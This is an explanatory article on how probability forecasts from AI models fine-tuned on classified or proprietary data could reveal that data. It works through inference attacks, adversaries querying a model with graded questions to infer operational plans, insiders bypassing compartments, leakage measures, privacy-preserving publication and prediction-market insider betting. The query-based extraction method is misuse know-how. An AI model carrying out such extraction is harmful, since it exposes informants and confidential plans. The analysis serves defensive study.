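# Can AI forecasts give away the confidential data a model was trained on?

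## What does it mean for a forecast to leak training data?

An AI forecast is a model's probability or range of values for something not yet known, such as whether a government will fall this year or how much wheat a country will export. Developers who want better forecasts can train a model on classified or proprietary documents. Those documents may shift the forecasts even if the model never reproduces a sentence from them, and a reader who notices the shift may work out part of what the documents contain. Forecasts leak confidential data when they let an outsider infer more about it than they otherwise could. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a forecasting model trained on classified data, so the evidence on the risk comes from mathematics, tests on other predictive models, and cases in which people bet on secrets.

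Suppose a defence ministry trains a model on its intelligence reports and publishes the model's forecasts every month. One forecast gives a 50% chance that a neighbouring government will seize a disputed island before the end of March, while analysts and journalists working from public information put the chance at about 6%. The published page contains no sources, intercepted messages or troop positions, but a reader who trusts the model now has reason to suspect that the ministry holds a report of a coming attack. The neighbouring government may suspect this too and start looking for whoever gave the ministry the information.

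### How a document becomes a number

Developers train a language model by showing it a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller scale, with material chosen for a particular job. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics, has described how this might work for a defence model. The model first learns the format of a briefing from unclassified military text. Then, on a system cut off from the internet, it learns from libraries of classified data on subjects that a forecaster would also want to know about, such as what a rival's navy can really do.

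Fine-tuning on the documents changes the model's weights but stores no copy of the documents in the model. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that US intelligence rules are written for records that an agency can find, share or delete, and that a model holds no such records. The changed weights are still enough to change the model's forecasts. If many of the ministry's reports describe landing craft gathering near the island, fine-tuning on them should raise the probability the model gives to a landing, much as reading them would raise an analyst's estimate. How reliably this happens is an empirical question, but a ministry that didn't expect it would have little reason to train a forecasting model on the reports.

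Models sometimes reproduce their training text, mostly passages that occur often or contain unusual patterns. Feldman considers this risk increasingly manageable. Developers can add noise during training under a scheme called differential privacy, which limits how much one unit of data can change the output. They can also filter outputs for sensitive categories of information, probe the model before release and log what it produces. Feldman's confidence may be justified for the problem he addresses, a model printing personal details about Americans. It does not carry over to forecasts, because an answer such as "50%" contains no names or coordinates for a filter to remove.

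A model can also use a document without training on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a library and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A report retrieved this way may change a forecast as much as one used in training, but an agency can choose which library the system searches for each user. Once a report has changed the weights, it affects the forecasts that every user of the model gets.

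Whether a reader can learn anything from the 50% depends partly on the model's record. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies: of the events to which it gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration describes a long run of forecasts, and it is compatible with knowing very little. If six disputes in a hundred end in a seizure, a model that answers 6% every time is well calibrated and gives away no secret. The 50% is informative because it lies far from the public baseline, the probability that a well-informed person or model would give using public information alone, and because past accuracy gives readers cause to take the distance seriously. A ministry that publishes good forecasts for years builds up that record itself. (The distance can run the other way too. A forecast of 6%, when everyone outside expects a coin-flip, suggests that the ministry has learned the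 operation is off.)

Readers can still mistake the cause of a forecast. The model may be overconfident on this kind of question, or it may have interpreted satellite pictures that anyone could buy better than the analysts did. The ministry can check by training a comparison model the same way but without the confidential reports. If that model also gives about 50%, the reports probably did not cause the forecast. Outsiders have no such model and must guess. Even a wrong guess can do harm, since a government that mistakenly suspects an informer may arrest someone.

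### What the secret might be

The forecast about the island could expose a record (a single item in the training data), such as the debriefing of a named naval officer. It could expose a property of the data set, such as the fact that four in ten reports concern the island, which would show an adversary where the ministry is directing its spies and satellites. Or it could expose a fact about the world, namely that the neighbouring government has ordered the operation.

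The distinction matters because a measure that protects one of these can leave another exposed. Suppose the ministry deletes the officer's debriefing before training. That protects the officer, but if five other reports describe the same order, the forecast stays near 50% and the order is as exposed as before.

Researchers who study attacks on models distinguish several kinds of inference about training data. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. For the officer, a record's presence is dangerous in itself because it shows that a conversation took place. Attribute inference means working out an unknown field of a training record when the attacker already knows the other fields. For example, someone who knows the date and place of a debriefing could infer the officer's unit. Property inference means working out a fact about the training set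 as a whole, such as the share of reports on one country.

A published forecast F leaks a secret S when an outsider who reasons correctly arrives at a different value for P(S | F, public information) than for P(S | public information), where the bar means "given". A correct guess about a record is therefore not always leakage. For example, an adversary might guess that a man living beside a naval base serves in the navy, but would have guessed the same if the model had never existed. Guessing a missing value from general statistical knowledge, without access to the model, is called imputation.

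None of the named attacks quite covers the order to seize the island, because the order is a fact about the world, not about the training data, and might not appear in any document. Reports of cancelled leave, fuel purchases and a call-up of landing-craft crews could together raise the forecast to 50%, even though nobody who wrote them knew of an order. A security officer could not then trace the leak to any single report.

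Machine-learning researchers also use "leakage" for a testing error in which a model has already seen the test data or the answers during training and so scores better than it should. In forecasting, this error produces look-ahead bias, where people credit a model with foresight although its training data already contained the outcome. This kind of leakage puts information into the model that should have been kept out, and it misleads anyone who believes the score. In the ministry's case, the reports are in the training data on purpose, and the harm comes from what outsiders can recover from the model.

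### Who is looking

An adversary such as a foreign intelligence service, a rival company or a trader can compare the published forecasts with the public baseline without stealing anything. The timing of a change can also point to the training data. If the forecast for the island rises from 7% to 50% in the week after the ministry retrains its model, and nothing in the news accounts for the rise, the obvious explanation is that the model was trained on new documents.

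Some adversaries can also ask their own questions, which can reveal much more. If an adversary asks for the chance of a seizure by the end of January, February and March, and gets 4%, 9% and 50%, the jump suggests that the seizure is planned for March. Further questions about ports, fuel or reservists might reveal more details of the plan.

Insiders with a lower clearance are the hardest to plan for, because they are supposed to use the model. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments and admit people only to those they need. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, as saying that "Compartmentalization goes out the window" when every analyst's assistant has learned everything. Raymond gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq who asks the assistant for the real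 names of agents in Asia. An agency could at least try to block requests for names. It is less clear what rule would stop the same analyst from asking how likely a Chinese missile programme is to slip by a year, since the question is ordinary and the answer is a number. Insiders also know more than the public to begin with, because they already have some secrets and may know which archives the model was trained on.

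### Why the question is practical now

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models in classified settings could read secret documents but not learn from them. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only company staff with a clearance would see it, in rare cases. Officials planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

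Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned in that report about leaks between parts of the department. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the danger was that one model serving the whole department could give people information above their clearance. Public exposure was not the concern in this account, because only the military would use the models. That reasoning holds only while the outputs stay inside the department. Officials might pass a forecast to an ally, put it in a budget document or read it out at a hearing, even if no outsider can use the model.

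On May 1 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks at two security grades, Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Level 6 is the standard for classified data, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material. The announcement is about deploying models and does not mention training them. The deals put the companies' models on networks that hold classified data, which the March plan requires, but they are not evidence that anyone has carried out that plan.

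The contracts might settle the matter, but the department has not released them. In a July 6 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that it had given "virtually no details" and asked for the full text of all eight agreements. Her ten questions are mainly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the choice of suppliers, and none directly addresses whether a company may train on classified data.

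Deployment has moved quickly since. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that about 90% of the move from Anthropic's models to other vendors' on classified systems was complete. The department had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use. No public report seems to have confirmed that any company has begun training a frontier model on classified data under the March plan, but fine-tuned models already run on classified networks. Feldman cites Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI adapted using military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence-community guides. Training on such documents would change few forecasts about islands.

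Interim guidance from the Director of National Intelligence in 2024 requires agencies that fine-tune a model on data about Americans to follow their existing rules on retaining and sharing it. Feldman expects cautious agencies to read this as ruling out in-house training. By contrast, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, encourages more customised models and wider access to them. It allows agencies to customise AI where commercial products are inadequate, and directs them to share the results across the national security enterprise where possible. It also ordered joint exchanges of data and models, "accessible across multiple enclaves", within 120 days. Each additional enclave adds users who may lack clearance for some of the training data, which is Mehta's concern on a larger scale.

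The Next Web (2026) reported in July that the computing company CoreWeave and a partner plan to sell a classified cloud for training models as well as running them. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) quotes an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, as saying that the agency will need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain" models on its classified data. The article describes a prototype that three of the laboratories trained together. Each laboratory kept its documents on site and shared only weights, which software then averaged into a single model. The researchers next want to build a model that will "not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". That goal is sensible for most purposes, but it doesn't prevent leaks through forecasts,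 because a model that has learned secret data well enough to predict from it can expose the data without having memorised any of it.

Companies face the same choice with lower stakes and fewer rules. German lists files a business might want to train on, including a drug company's research reports and an investment bank's due diligence memos, and warns that the right prompts could expose the contents of any of them. That probably overstates how readily models recite their training text, but a model could give away a bank's secret without reciting anything. A bank might fine-tune an assistant on its memos and let clients use it. If a client asks how likely a certain manufacturer is to receive a takeover bid this year, the assistant might answer 45% when market analysts would say 5%. The client could then trade on that difference the same afternoon without having seen a memo.

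## How much can a published probability reveal?

When the assistant's probability is 45% and the market's is 5%, the bank's client first has to decide how much to trust the assistant. Dawid and Mortera (2018), in *A Note on Prediction Markets*, describe a case in which the client should trust it completely. They call a forecaster an expert relative to a reader if the forecaster started with the same probabilities as the reader for everything relevant and has since seen everything the reader has seen, and possibly more. A reader who learns only the expert's probability for an event should adopt it.

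The proof takes a few lines of algebra and relies on the reader and the expert having started from the same beliefs. The reader doesn't know what evidence led the expert to 50%, but would also have arrived at 50% after seeing it. Because this holds for any evidence that could have led the expert to 50%, the reader can adopt that probability without seeing the evidence.

Forecasting models meet these conditions only roughly. A model that finished training in January was not trained on February's newspapers, so a reader in March has information that the model lacks. Readers may also doubt that the model weighs evidence as they would, or that the ministry publishes the model's actual number. The result also applies only to readers without private information. The neighbouring government knows whether it has ordered a landing, so it has no reason to adopt the ministry's 50%.

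People can also adopt a forecast without learning the evidence behind it. Dawid and Mortera imagine two people who each toss a fair coin in private and then forecast whether the coins match. Each says 50% whatever their own coin showed, so the forecasts reveal nothing about either coin, although the two results together would settle the question. A secret can therefore be highly relevant to an event without affecting a forecast, if it matters only in combination with something the forecaster doesn't know.

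### Accuracy that comes from secrets

A forecast that improves on public knowledge always gives something away, and the logarithmic score measures how much. This score penalises a forecaster by −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. The penalty for a forecast of 50% is 1 bit whether or not the seizure happens. For a forecast of 6%, it is 4.06 bits if the seizure happens and 0.09 bits if it doesn't. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

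Write E for the event, W for the public information and D for the confidential data. Someone who knows only W can get the expected penalty down to H(E | W), the entropy of E, which measures how uncertain the event remains. Someone who also has D can get it down to H(E | W, D). The expected gain from having the secret data is therefore

H(E | W) − H(E | W, D) = I(E; D | W).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the event and the data, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals, on average, about the other. *On Experiments* (2025) derives this identity for the case without W. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) covers the case with W. It also proves that when a question has three or more possible answers, mutual information is the only measure of the benefit, apart from the choice of units,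 that meets a basic consistency requirement. Other measures also meet it for yes-or-no questions, so counting in bits is a convenience in the island example.

The model computes its forecast F from D and W, and processing data cannot add information to it. If F is the correct probability given D and W, it also keeps everything that the data has to say about whether the event will happen. Together these facts give

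gain in accuracy = I(E; F | W) ≤ I(D; F | W).

The last term is what a reader of the forecast learns about the confidential data. A ministry that beats the public baseline by using its secrets must release at least as many bits about those secrets as it gains in accuracy. (Any gain that comes from reading public evidence more skilfully is exempt.)

Suppose that, over many similar months, the ministry publishes a forecast of 50% in one month out of 23 and 4% in the other 22, so that its average forecast matches the public 6%. The baseline's penalty averages 0.33 bits a month and the ministry's averages 0.28, so the ministry gains about 0.05 bits. A reader learns roughly 0.26 bits a month about the data, five times as much. Both averages are small because the ministry has nothing unusual to report in most months. In the month when it publishes 50%, the forecast alone reveals 4.5 bits.

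### From a forecast back to an order

What a reader would really like to know is whether the neighbouring government has already ordered the operation. Suppose readers put the chance of that at 3%, and think that an order makes a seizure 90% likely. Orders then account for 0.03 × 0.90, or 2.7 percentage points, of the 6% baseline. The other 3.3 points must come from the 97% of cases without an order, so the chance of a seizure in those cases is 3.3/97, about 3.4%. (The government might decide later, or a local commander might act alone.)

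Then the ministry publishes 50%. The odds of a seizure go from 6:94 to 50:50, a rise of about 15.7-fold. Let q be the probability of an order given everything in the ministry's data. If that data bears on the seizure only through the order, the forecast has to satisfy

0.50 = 0.90q + 0.034(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.54. A reader can do this sum as well as the ministry can. By the same reasoning that led the reader to adopt the forecast, belief in the order should go from 3% to about 54%. Other forecasts convert in the same way:

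| Published chance of a seizure | Reader's belief in the order |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | 0% |
| 6% | 3% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 100% |

The odds on the order rise about 38-fold, much more than the odds on the seizure. Over the 23 months in the earlier example, the forecasts also carry more information about the order (0.09 bits a month) than about the seizure they are supposed to predict (0.05).

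What readers infer about the secret depends on figures they have to guess, and those guesses can have counterintuitive effects. If an order made a seizure only 60% likely instead of 90%, readers would have to believe the order was 82% likely, because a weaker link requires a more probable order to produce the same 50% forecast. Two analysts who agree on the baseline and read the same forecast can therefore reach quite different conclusions about the secret.

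They can also disagree about what the secret is. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the neighbouring leader is gravely ill, and that a deputy would then probably seize the island to secure the succession, making a seizure 60% likely. Suppose too that an order and an illness can't both be true, and that with neither, the chance of a seizure is 2.2%. The public baseline is still 6%. But a forecast of 50% now fits a 54% chance of an order with no chance of illness, an 83% chance of illness with no chance of an order, or many combinations in between, so the reader can't work out either probability from the forecast alone.

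A forecast on a related question supplies the missing equation. Suppose the ministry also publishes the chance that the leader will leave office by June, and readers think this is 70% likely if the leader is gravely ill and 5% likely otherwise. If the ministry's figure is 6%, the chance of illness is about 1.5% and the chance of an order is 53%. If the figure is 50%, the chance of illness is 69% and the chance of an order is only 9%. Readers can work this out even though neither forecast mentions orders or doctors.

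Each further question for which the explanations imply different forecasts narrows the possibilities again. Dawid and Mortera show an extreme case using data on 82 cars. One imaginary expert knows eleven facts about a car, and another knows nine different ones. They take turns forecasting its price, each taking account of the other's latest forecast. By the tenth round their forecasts agree, and the second expert has in effect revealed all nine private facts by announcing only prices. Both experts know the exact statistical model and publish exact figures, which makes the facts far easier to recover than they would be from a language model. Still, an adversary who can ask a model many questions is in a position similar to the first expert's.

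### The most that a scale can carry

A forecast in whole percentages from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, of information. That would be enough to identify one officer among 101 if somebody deliberately used the forecast as a code. Twelve monthly forecasts can carry at most about 80 bits, but a real series will carry far less because forecasts mostly repeat from one month to the next. Rounding to fewer possible values lowers the maximum, but that alone doesn't show whether rounding protects a particular secret.

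The average number of bits leaked can also be a poor measure of risk. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) compares two systems that handle the same secret. For a 64-bit key, the first system reveals the whole key an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals the first nine bits. The second leaks slightly more as measured by mutual information, at 9 bits against about 8.2. But a thief has at least a one-in-eight chance of guessing the key from the first system, and only a one-in-2⁵⁵ chance from the second.

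Issa and colleagues propose a measure called maximal leakage that handles this case correctly. An adversary wants to guess something that depends on the secret data, and seeing the output multiplies the chance of a correct guess by some factor. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of that factor for whichever target makes it largest. A leakage of ℓ bits therefore means that no guess about the data becomes more than 2^ℓ times as likely to succeed. Maximal leakage is 61 bits for the first system and 9 for the second.

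The definition seems to require a search through every possible target, but the authors show that it reduces to a short formula. For secret data x and output y,

L = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x).

Maximal leakage is the logarithm of a sum over all possible outputs, where each output contributes its probability under the secret that makes it most likely. If the output does not depend on the secret, the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero. If the model always gives the same forecast for the same data, each forecast that can occur contributes 1, so the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible forecasts. When all 101 whole percentages can occur, this gives the ceiling of 6.66 bits. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information. It suits a security officer who does not know what an adversary is after, because the officer needs to know only which secrets are possible, not how probable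 each one is.

Maximal leakage can understate what a single forecast reveals, because it averages over all the forecasts the ministry might have published. A ministry that only ever publishes 4% or 50% has a maximal leakage of just 1 bit, which means that publication at most doubles an adversary's chance of guessing right, on average. But the 50% forecast, which appears only one month in 23, raised belief in the order 18-fold, from 3% to 54%. Issa and colleagues say they tolerate an output that gives a secret away if it is rare enough, but a ministry with an informer to protect may not.

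### When public evidence has nearly settled the question

Some questions leave a secret little to add. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, uses a standard formula for how far a private clue should move a forecast of a quantity:

β = P / (P + ν).

P is the variance that remains after the forecaster has used the public evidence, ν is the variance of the clue's error, and β is the weight given to the clue. The formula assumes that the uncertainties are normally distributed and that the clue's error is independent of everything else.

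Suppose public evidence predicts a country's wheat exports with a typical error of 2 million tonnes, and a secret report has a typical error of the same size. Squaring these errors gives P = ν = 4, so β is one half, and a report 3 million tonnes above the public estimate raises the forecast by 1.5 million. If satellite pictures that anyone can buy reduce the public error to 1 million tonnes, P falls to 1 and β to one fifth, and the same 3-million-tonne gap raises the forecast by only 0.6 million.

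The smaller movement is harder to notice, but that alone doesn't protect the report's figure. A reader who knows the weight can divide by it and recover the figure from either forecast, as long as the ministry publishes the exact number. The benefit of using the report shrinks more reliably, from half a bit of reduced uncertainty about exports when public evidence is poor to only 0.16 bits when it is good. An agency that lets secret data into forecasts on nearly settled questions therefore risks exposing it for very little gain in accuracy.

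It is less clear how closely language models follow the formula. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the later GPT-6.1 Sol anonymous accounts for 50 company-quarters, along with an invented research note that predicted either a good or a bad earnings surprise. When the prompt also included past share returns, a one-unit change in the note moved GPT-5.2's forecast by 0.749 and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.707, about 6% less. That fits the formula if the newer model extracts more from public records. But without the returns, the responses had been smaller, at 0.705 for GPT-5.2 and 0.684 for GPT-6.1 Sol, whereas under the formula more public evidence should make models rely less on the note. The note was also in the prompt, and a report learned in training might affect forecasts differently.

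### Publishing without moving belief in the secret

*Privacy Preserving Signals* (Strack and Yang, 2023) shows when an agency can publish something useful without changing readers' beliefs about the secret. The paper defines a signal as any rule that turns what the publisher knows into something readers see. A signal is privacy-preserving if every message it can produce leaves the probability readers assign to the secret unchanged.

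Suppose the secret is whether the ministry has an informer in the neighbour's main port, and outsiders think this as likely as not. Without an informer, the model's forecast of a seizure is 5% or 7%, equally often. With one, the model has more information and its forecast moves further from the baseline, to 1% or 11%, again equally often. Publishing the exact forecast would then immediately reveal that the informer exists, because the model forecasts 1% or 11% only when there is one.

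The ministry can instead publish whether its forecast is the lower or the higher of the two possible in its actual situation. "Lower" means 1% if there is an informer and 5% if there isn't, so a reader should put the chance of a seizure at 3%. "Higher" means 11% or 7%, so the reader should put it at 9%. The ministry can therefore publish 3% or 9% in place of the labels. Both numbers are calibrated, and the reader's belief that there is an informer stays at 50% either way. These forecasts keep about three-fifths of the accuracy that the exact figures would have added to the baseline.

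Strack and Yang call the general version a quantile signal. It reports where the true value ranks among the values possible given the secret, and it has the same distribution whatever the secret is. They prove that no other privacy-preserving signal is more informative for readers who care only about the expected value, as anyone using a probability does. The ministry has to use the secret to hide it, because "lower" stands for a different forecast when there is an informer.

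*Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) studies the same problem through a recommender who wants to tell an employer whether an applicant is qualified without revealing the applicant's age. When there are only two possible answers, the paper finds a single best recommendation, whatever the employer means to do with it. But it assumes that the recommender knows for certain whether the applicant is qualified, and no forecaster knows whether the island will fall. The informer example avoids this problem by treating the model's own forecast as the known quantity. The example also needs a secret that the ministry knows for certain, such as whether it has an informer. The ministry can usually only estimate whether a foreign government has given an order.

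Forecasts pose a further difficulty because everyone eventually learns what happened. If the ministry says 3% and the seizure takes place, a reader can reason that the seizure was five times as likely under a true forecast of 5% as under one of 1%, so belief in the informer falls from 50% to 17%. If the ministry said 9%, a seizure raises that belief to 61%. If the ministry had published nothing, the seizure would not have changed the reader's belief about the informer. Strack and Yang have a version of their result for facts that are already public when the signal is released, but a forecast's outcome is not public at that point.

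All of this fails when the secret is the event itself. If readers must go on thinking that a seizure has a 6% chance, the ministry can only publish a forecast of 6%. The ordered operation has the same problem, because the secret data bears on the seizure only through the order. Keeping readers' belief in the order at 3% fixes the forecast at 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.034 × 0.97, which is the public 6% again. The informer could stay hidden because the presence of an informer and the prospect of a seizure are separate facts, but many of the questions that make secret data valuable lack that separation.

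An agency could settle for partial protection. In *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, Xu and Zhao (2025) look for the most informative signal a publisher can release when it limits how much readers may learn about the secret. They show that the best signals work in two stages. The publisher first releases the permitted hint about the secret, with as little other detail as possible, and then adds a second signal that reveals nothing more about the secret. They do not have a method that works for every kind of limit, and they acknowledge that the calculations can be demanding.

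They do solve the problem for one limit, which caps the factor by which the odds on a secret may rise or fall. Suppose the ministry allows the odds on the order to double or halve at most. Belief in the order can then range from 1.5% to 5.8%. The second stage adds nothing, because the data bears on a seizure only through the order, so the published forecast has to stay between 4.7% and 8.4%. To publish its actual forecast of 50%, the ministry would have to let the odds on the order rise 38-fold.

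## What happens when people bet on secret knowledge?

The ministry and its island are fictional, but real secrets appear to have moved public probabilities on prediction markets. Traders buy and sell shares that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 8 cents implies a chance of about 8%. Someone who knows of a secret plan can buy shares while they are cheap, which tends to push the price up. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*, points out that the leading exchange, Polymarket, runs on a public blockchain, which makes insiders' bets unusually easy for adversaries to exploit. The blockchain also lets researchers review past trades.

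### The Maduro bets

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier, with betting on the raid while helping to plan it. *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, a Justice Department press release, alleges that he worked on the operation from about December 8, opened a Polymarket account on December 26 and then placed about 13 bets. Each bet backed one of four outcomes by the end of January: US forces in Venezuela, an invasion, Maduro's removal, or President Trump invoking war powers. Van Dyke allegedly bet about $33,000 in total and made a profit of about $410,000.

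Van Dyke had signed agreements never to "divulge, publish, or reveal by writing, words, conduct, or otherwise" classified information about military operations. The word "conduct" matters because a bet contains no classified text. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), the Justice Department and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had never alleged insider trading on a prediction market before this case.

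Van Dyke pleaded not guilty on April 28 (PBS NewsHour, *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel*, 2026). Jury selection took place on December 7, and lawyers were expected to make their opening statements the next day (Fisher, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*, 2026). The defence says the bets broke no laws. Prosecutors reply that it has long been a crime to profit from information one has promised to keep confidential.

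### What the price showed before the raid

The CFTC's complaint concerns the contract on whether Maduro would be out by January 31. It alleges that Van Dyke bought more than 436,000 shares and made over $404,000, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market*. That works out at about 7 cents a share, so the price can't have reflected much of the plan while Van Dyke was buying. Newser's *Prediction Traders Rapidly Wagered on Maduro's Ouster* (2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s record of the price:

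| US Eastern time | Implied chance of Maduro's removal | Public events |
|---|---|---|
| December 17 | 24.5% | Trump had ordered a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers the day before |
| The week before the raid | 5–6% | |
| January 2, before 10 p.m. | 8.5% | |
| January 3, just before 1 a.m. | 12.5% | The US had told its commercial aircraft to leave Venezuelan airspace around midnight |
| About 1:45 a.m. | about 50% | Explosions in Caracas from 1 a.m. |
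| Shortly after 2 a.m. | about 67% | |
| 4:10 a.m. | 36.5% | |
| About 4:20 a.m. | 95.5% | Trump announced the capture |

Probably no one could have inferred the operation from this price beforehand. On the evening of January 2, it was about a third of its December level. It had risen to 12.5% by the time of the explosions, but the order to aircraft, which was public, explains some of that rise. A separate contract, on whether Maduro would be in US custody by the end of January, matched the actual plan more closely. Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026) reported that its price stayed low until around the time of Trump's announcement, apart from a slight bump near 3 a.m.

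The insider's bets may still have had some effect. The last came at 9:58 p.m. on January 2, according to Wealth Professional's *A trader’s US$410,000 Maduro bet win*, around the time the price edged up to 8.5%. But a rise from 5.5% to 8.5% increases the odds only 1.6-fold, whereas the ministry's 50% forecast raised the odds of a seizure nearly 16-fold.

A market price combines the insider's bets with everyone else's. Bettors put about $11 million into the January contract, so $33,000 was a tiny share of it. To raise the price to their own estimate, an insider would have to keep buying from everyone who disagreed, at a higher price each time. Michigan Public's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026) reported that the bettor staked the money hours before Trump ordered the operation, so even the planners couldn't be certain it would happen.

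Individual bets may have revealed more than the price did. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, describes a $20,000 bet the account placed about five hours before the raid. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that more than half of long-shot bets (at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less) on Polymarket's military and defence contracts succeed. If those prices were accurate, at most about 35% would succeed. A reader who saw the $20,000 bet and knew this success rate might have put the chance of a raid well above 8.5%. However, bets at 8 cents probably succeed less often than the group as a whole, and the overall rate may depend on a handful of events because people who bet on the same event win or lose together. The Collective also found that professional traders appear to copy likely insiders,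 which would make the signal easier to notice.

Prices were also low before the US-Israeli strike on Iran on February 28. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on the strike. One first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. A contract on whether Ali Khamenei would stop being Iran's supreme leader by the end of March stood at 27% hours before the attack that killed him, according to the Lowy Institute, although it had reached 44.5% in January. The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* says it is unknown whether Iran's security services were watching these markets.

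These cases probably understate how far a secret can move a price. They attracted attention because cheap shares paid out enormous profits. If a secret had already pushed the price to 80%, there would have been much less profit to make, and the case would have been less likely to attract attention.

A series of correct bets can also give an anonymous account a reputation, so that anyone following it has more reason to believe its later bets. Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian over bets on Polymarket in an indictment unsealed on February 12, according to The Cipher Brief. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* says the bets were on the timing of strikes on Iran, were right about four military developments and made $150,000.

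### How many bettors know something?

Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) analyzed Polymarket's transaction history for 2023 to 2025, which covers 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion in trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their main test. They reran each account's history 10,000 times, keeping its choice of events, stakes and timing but choosing the direction of its bets at random. An account counted as skilled if its actual profit was higher than in at least 95% of the reruns.

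About 3.14% of accounts passed, and their trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. The authors conclude that prices come to reflect information mostly through this small group's trading. Some accounts must have passed by luck, but 44% of those that passed on one set of events passed again on another. In published studies of mutual-fund managers, the equivalent figure is roughly 10%.

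The test detects skill, which need not involve secrets. Sports contracts make up 42% of the markets, and someone who acts quickly on news of basketball injuries could pass. A soldier who bets on a single operation would fail, because the test needs many separate events to tell skill from luck. Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined three accounts that had bet on Maduro's removal, and the test classed all three as lucky.

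They therefore used a second rule to look for possible insiders. It flags an account that was opened in the seven days before an event, bets only on that event, stops betting afterwards, and has at least $1,000 in trades and at least $1,000 in profit. The 1,950 accounts it flagged had a median profit of $2,758 and included the three Maduro accounts. One of those three had made $409,882 on trades of $33,933, almost exactly the figures in the indictment, although nobody has published proof that it was Van Dyke's. The other two were opened less than nine hours before the raid and together made about $217,000.

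Nechepurenko warns that the rule could also catch newcomers drawn in by the news, automated accounts built for one event and people collecting sign-up promotions. Nobody knows how many of the 1,950 had secret information. No one could have applied the full rule on the evening of January 2, because it depends on profits and on what the account does later.

The flagged accounts' bets strongly predicted outcomes, which is unsurprising because the rule only picks accounts that made money. But their trading didn't significantly reduce the market's pricing errors. If many of the accounts belonged to insiders, their knowledge did little to make the public probabilities more accurate.

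Mitts and Ofir screened two years of Polymarket contracts, ending in February 2026, and flagged over 210,000 bets as suspicious, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. Their screen combines a bet's size compared with other people's bets, its size compared with the same trader's other bets, its timing, its profitability, and how consistently the trader backed one side. The flagged bets won nearly 70% of the time and earned an estimated $143 million. Since the screen favours profitable bets, the win rate can't show how many of the bettors had inside information, and Mitts says the scope of the problem is "open for debate".

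### Measuring a leak from the price alone

All these methods need records of who bet what. Someone reading an AI's forecasts would see only the probabilities, and Nechepurenko has proposed a measure that works from those. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines the Information Leakage Score as

ILS = (p_news − p_open) / (outcome − p_open).

Here p_open is the price when the market opens and p_news is the price when the news becomes public. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.6 means 60% of the movement from the opening price to the final outcome came before the news. Most documented insider cases involve contracts with a deadline, so a variant of the score uses the price one minute before the event became public.

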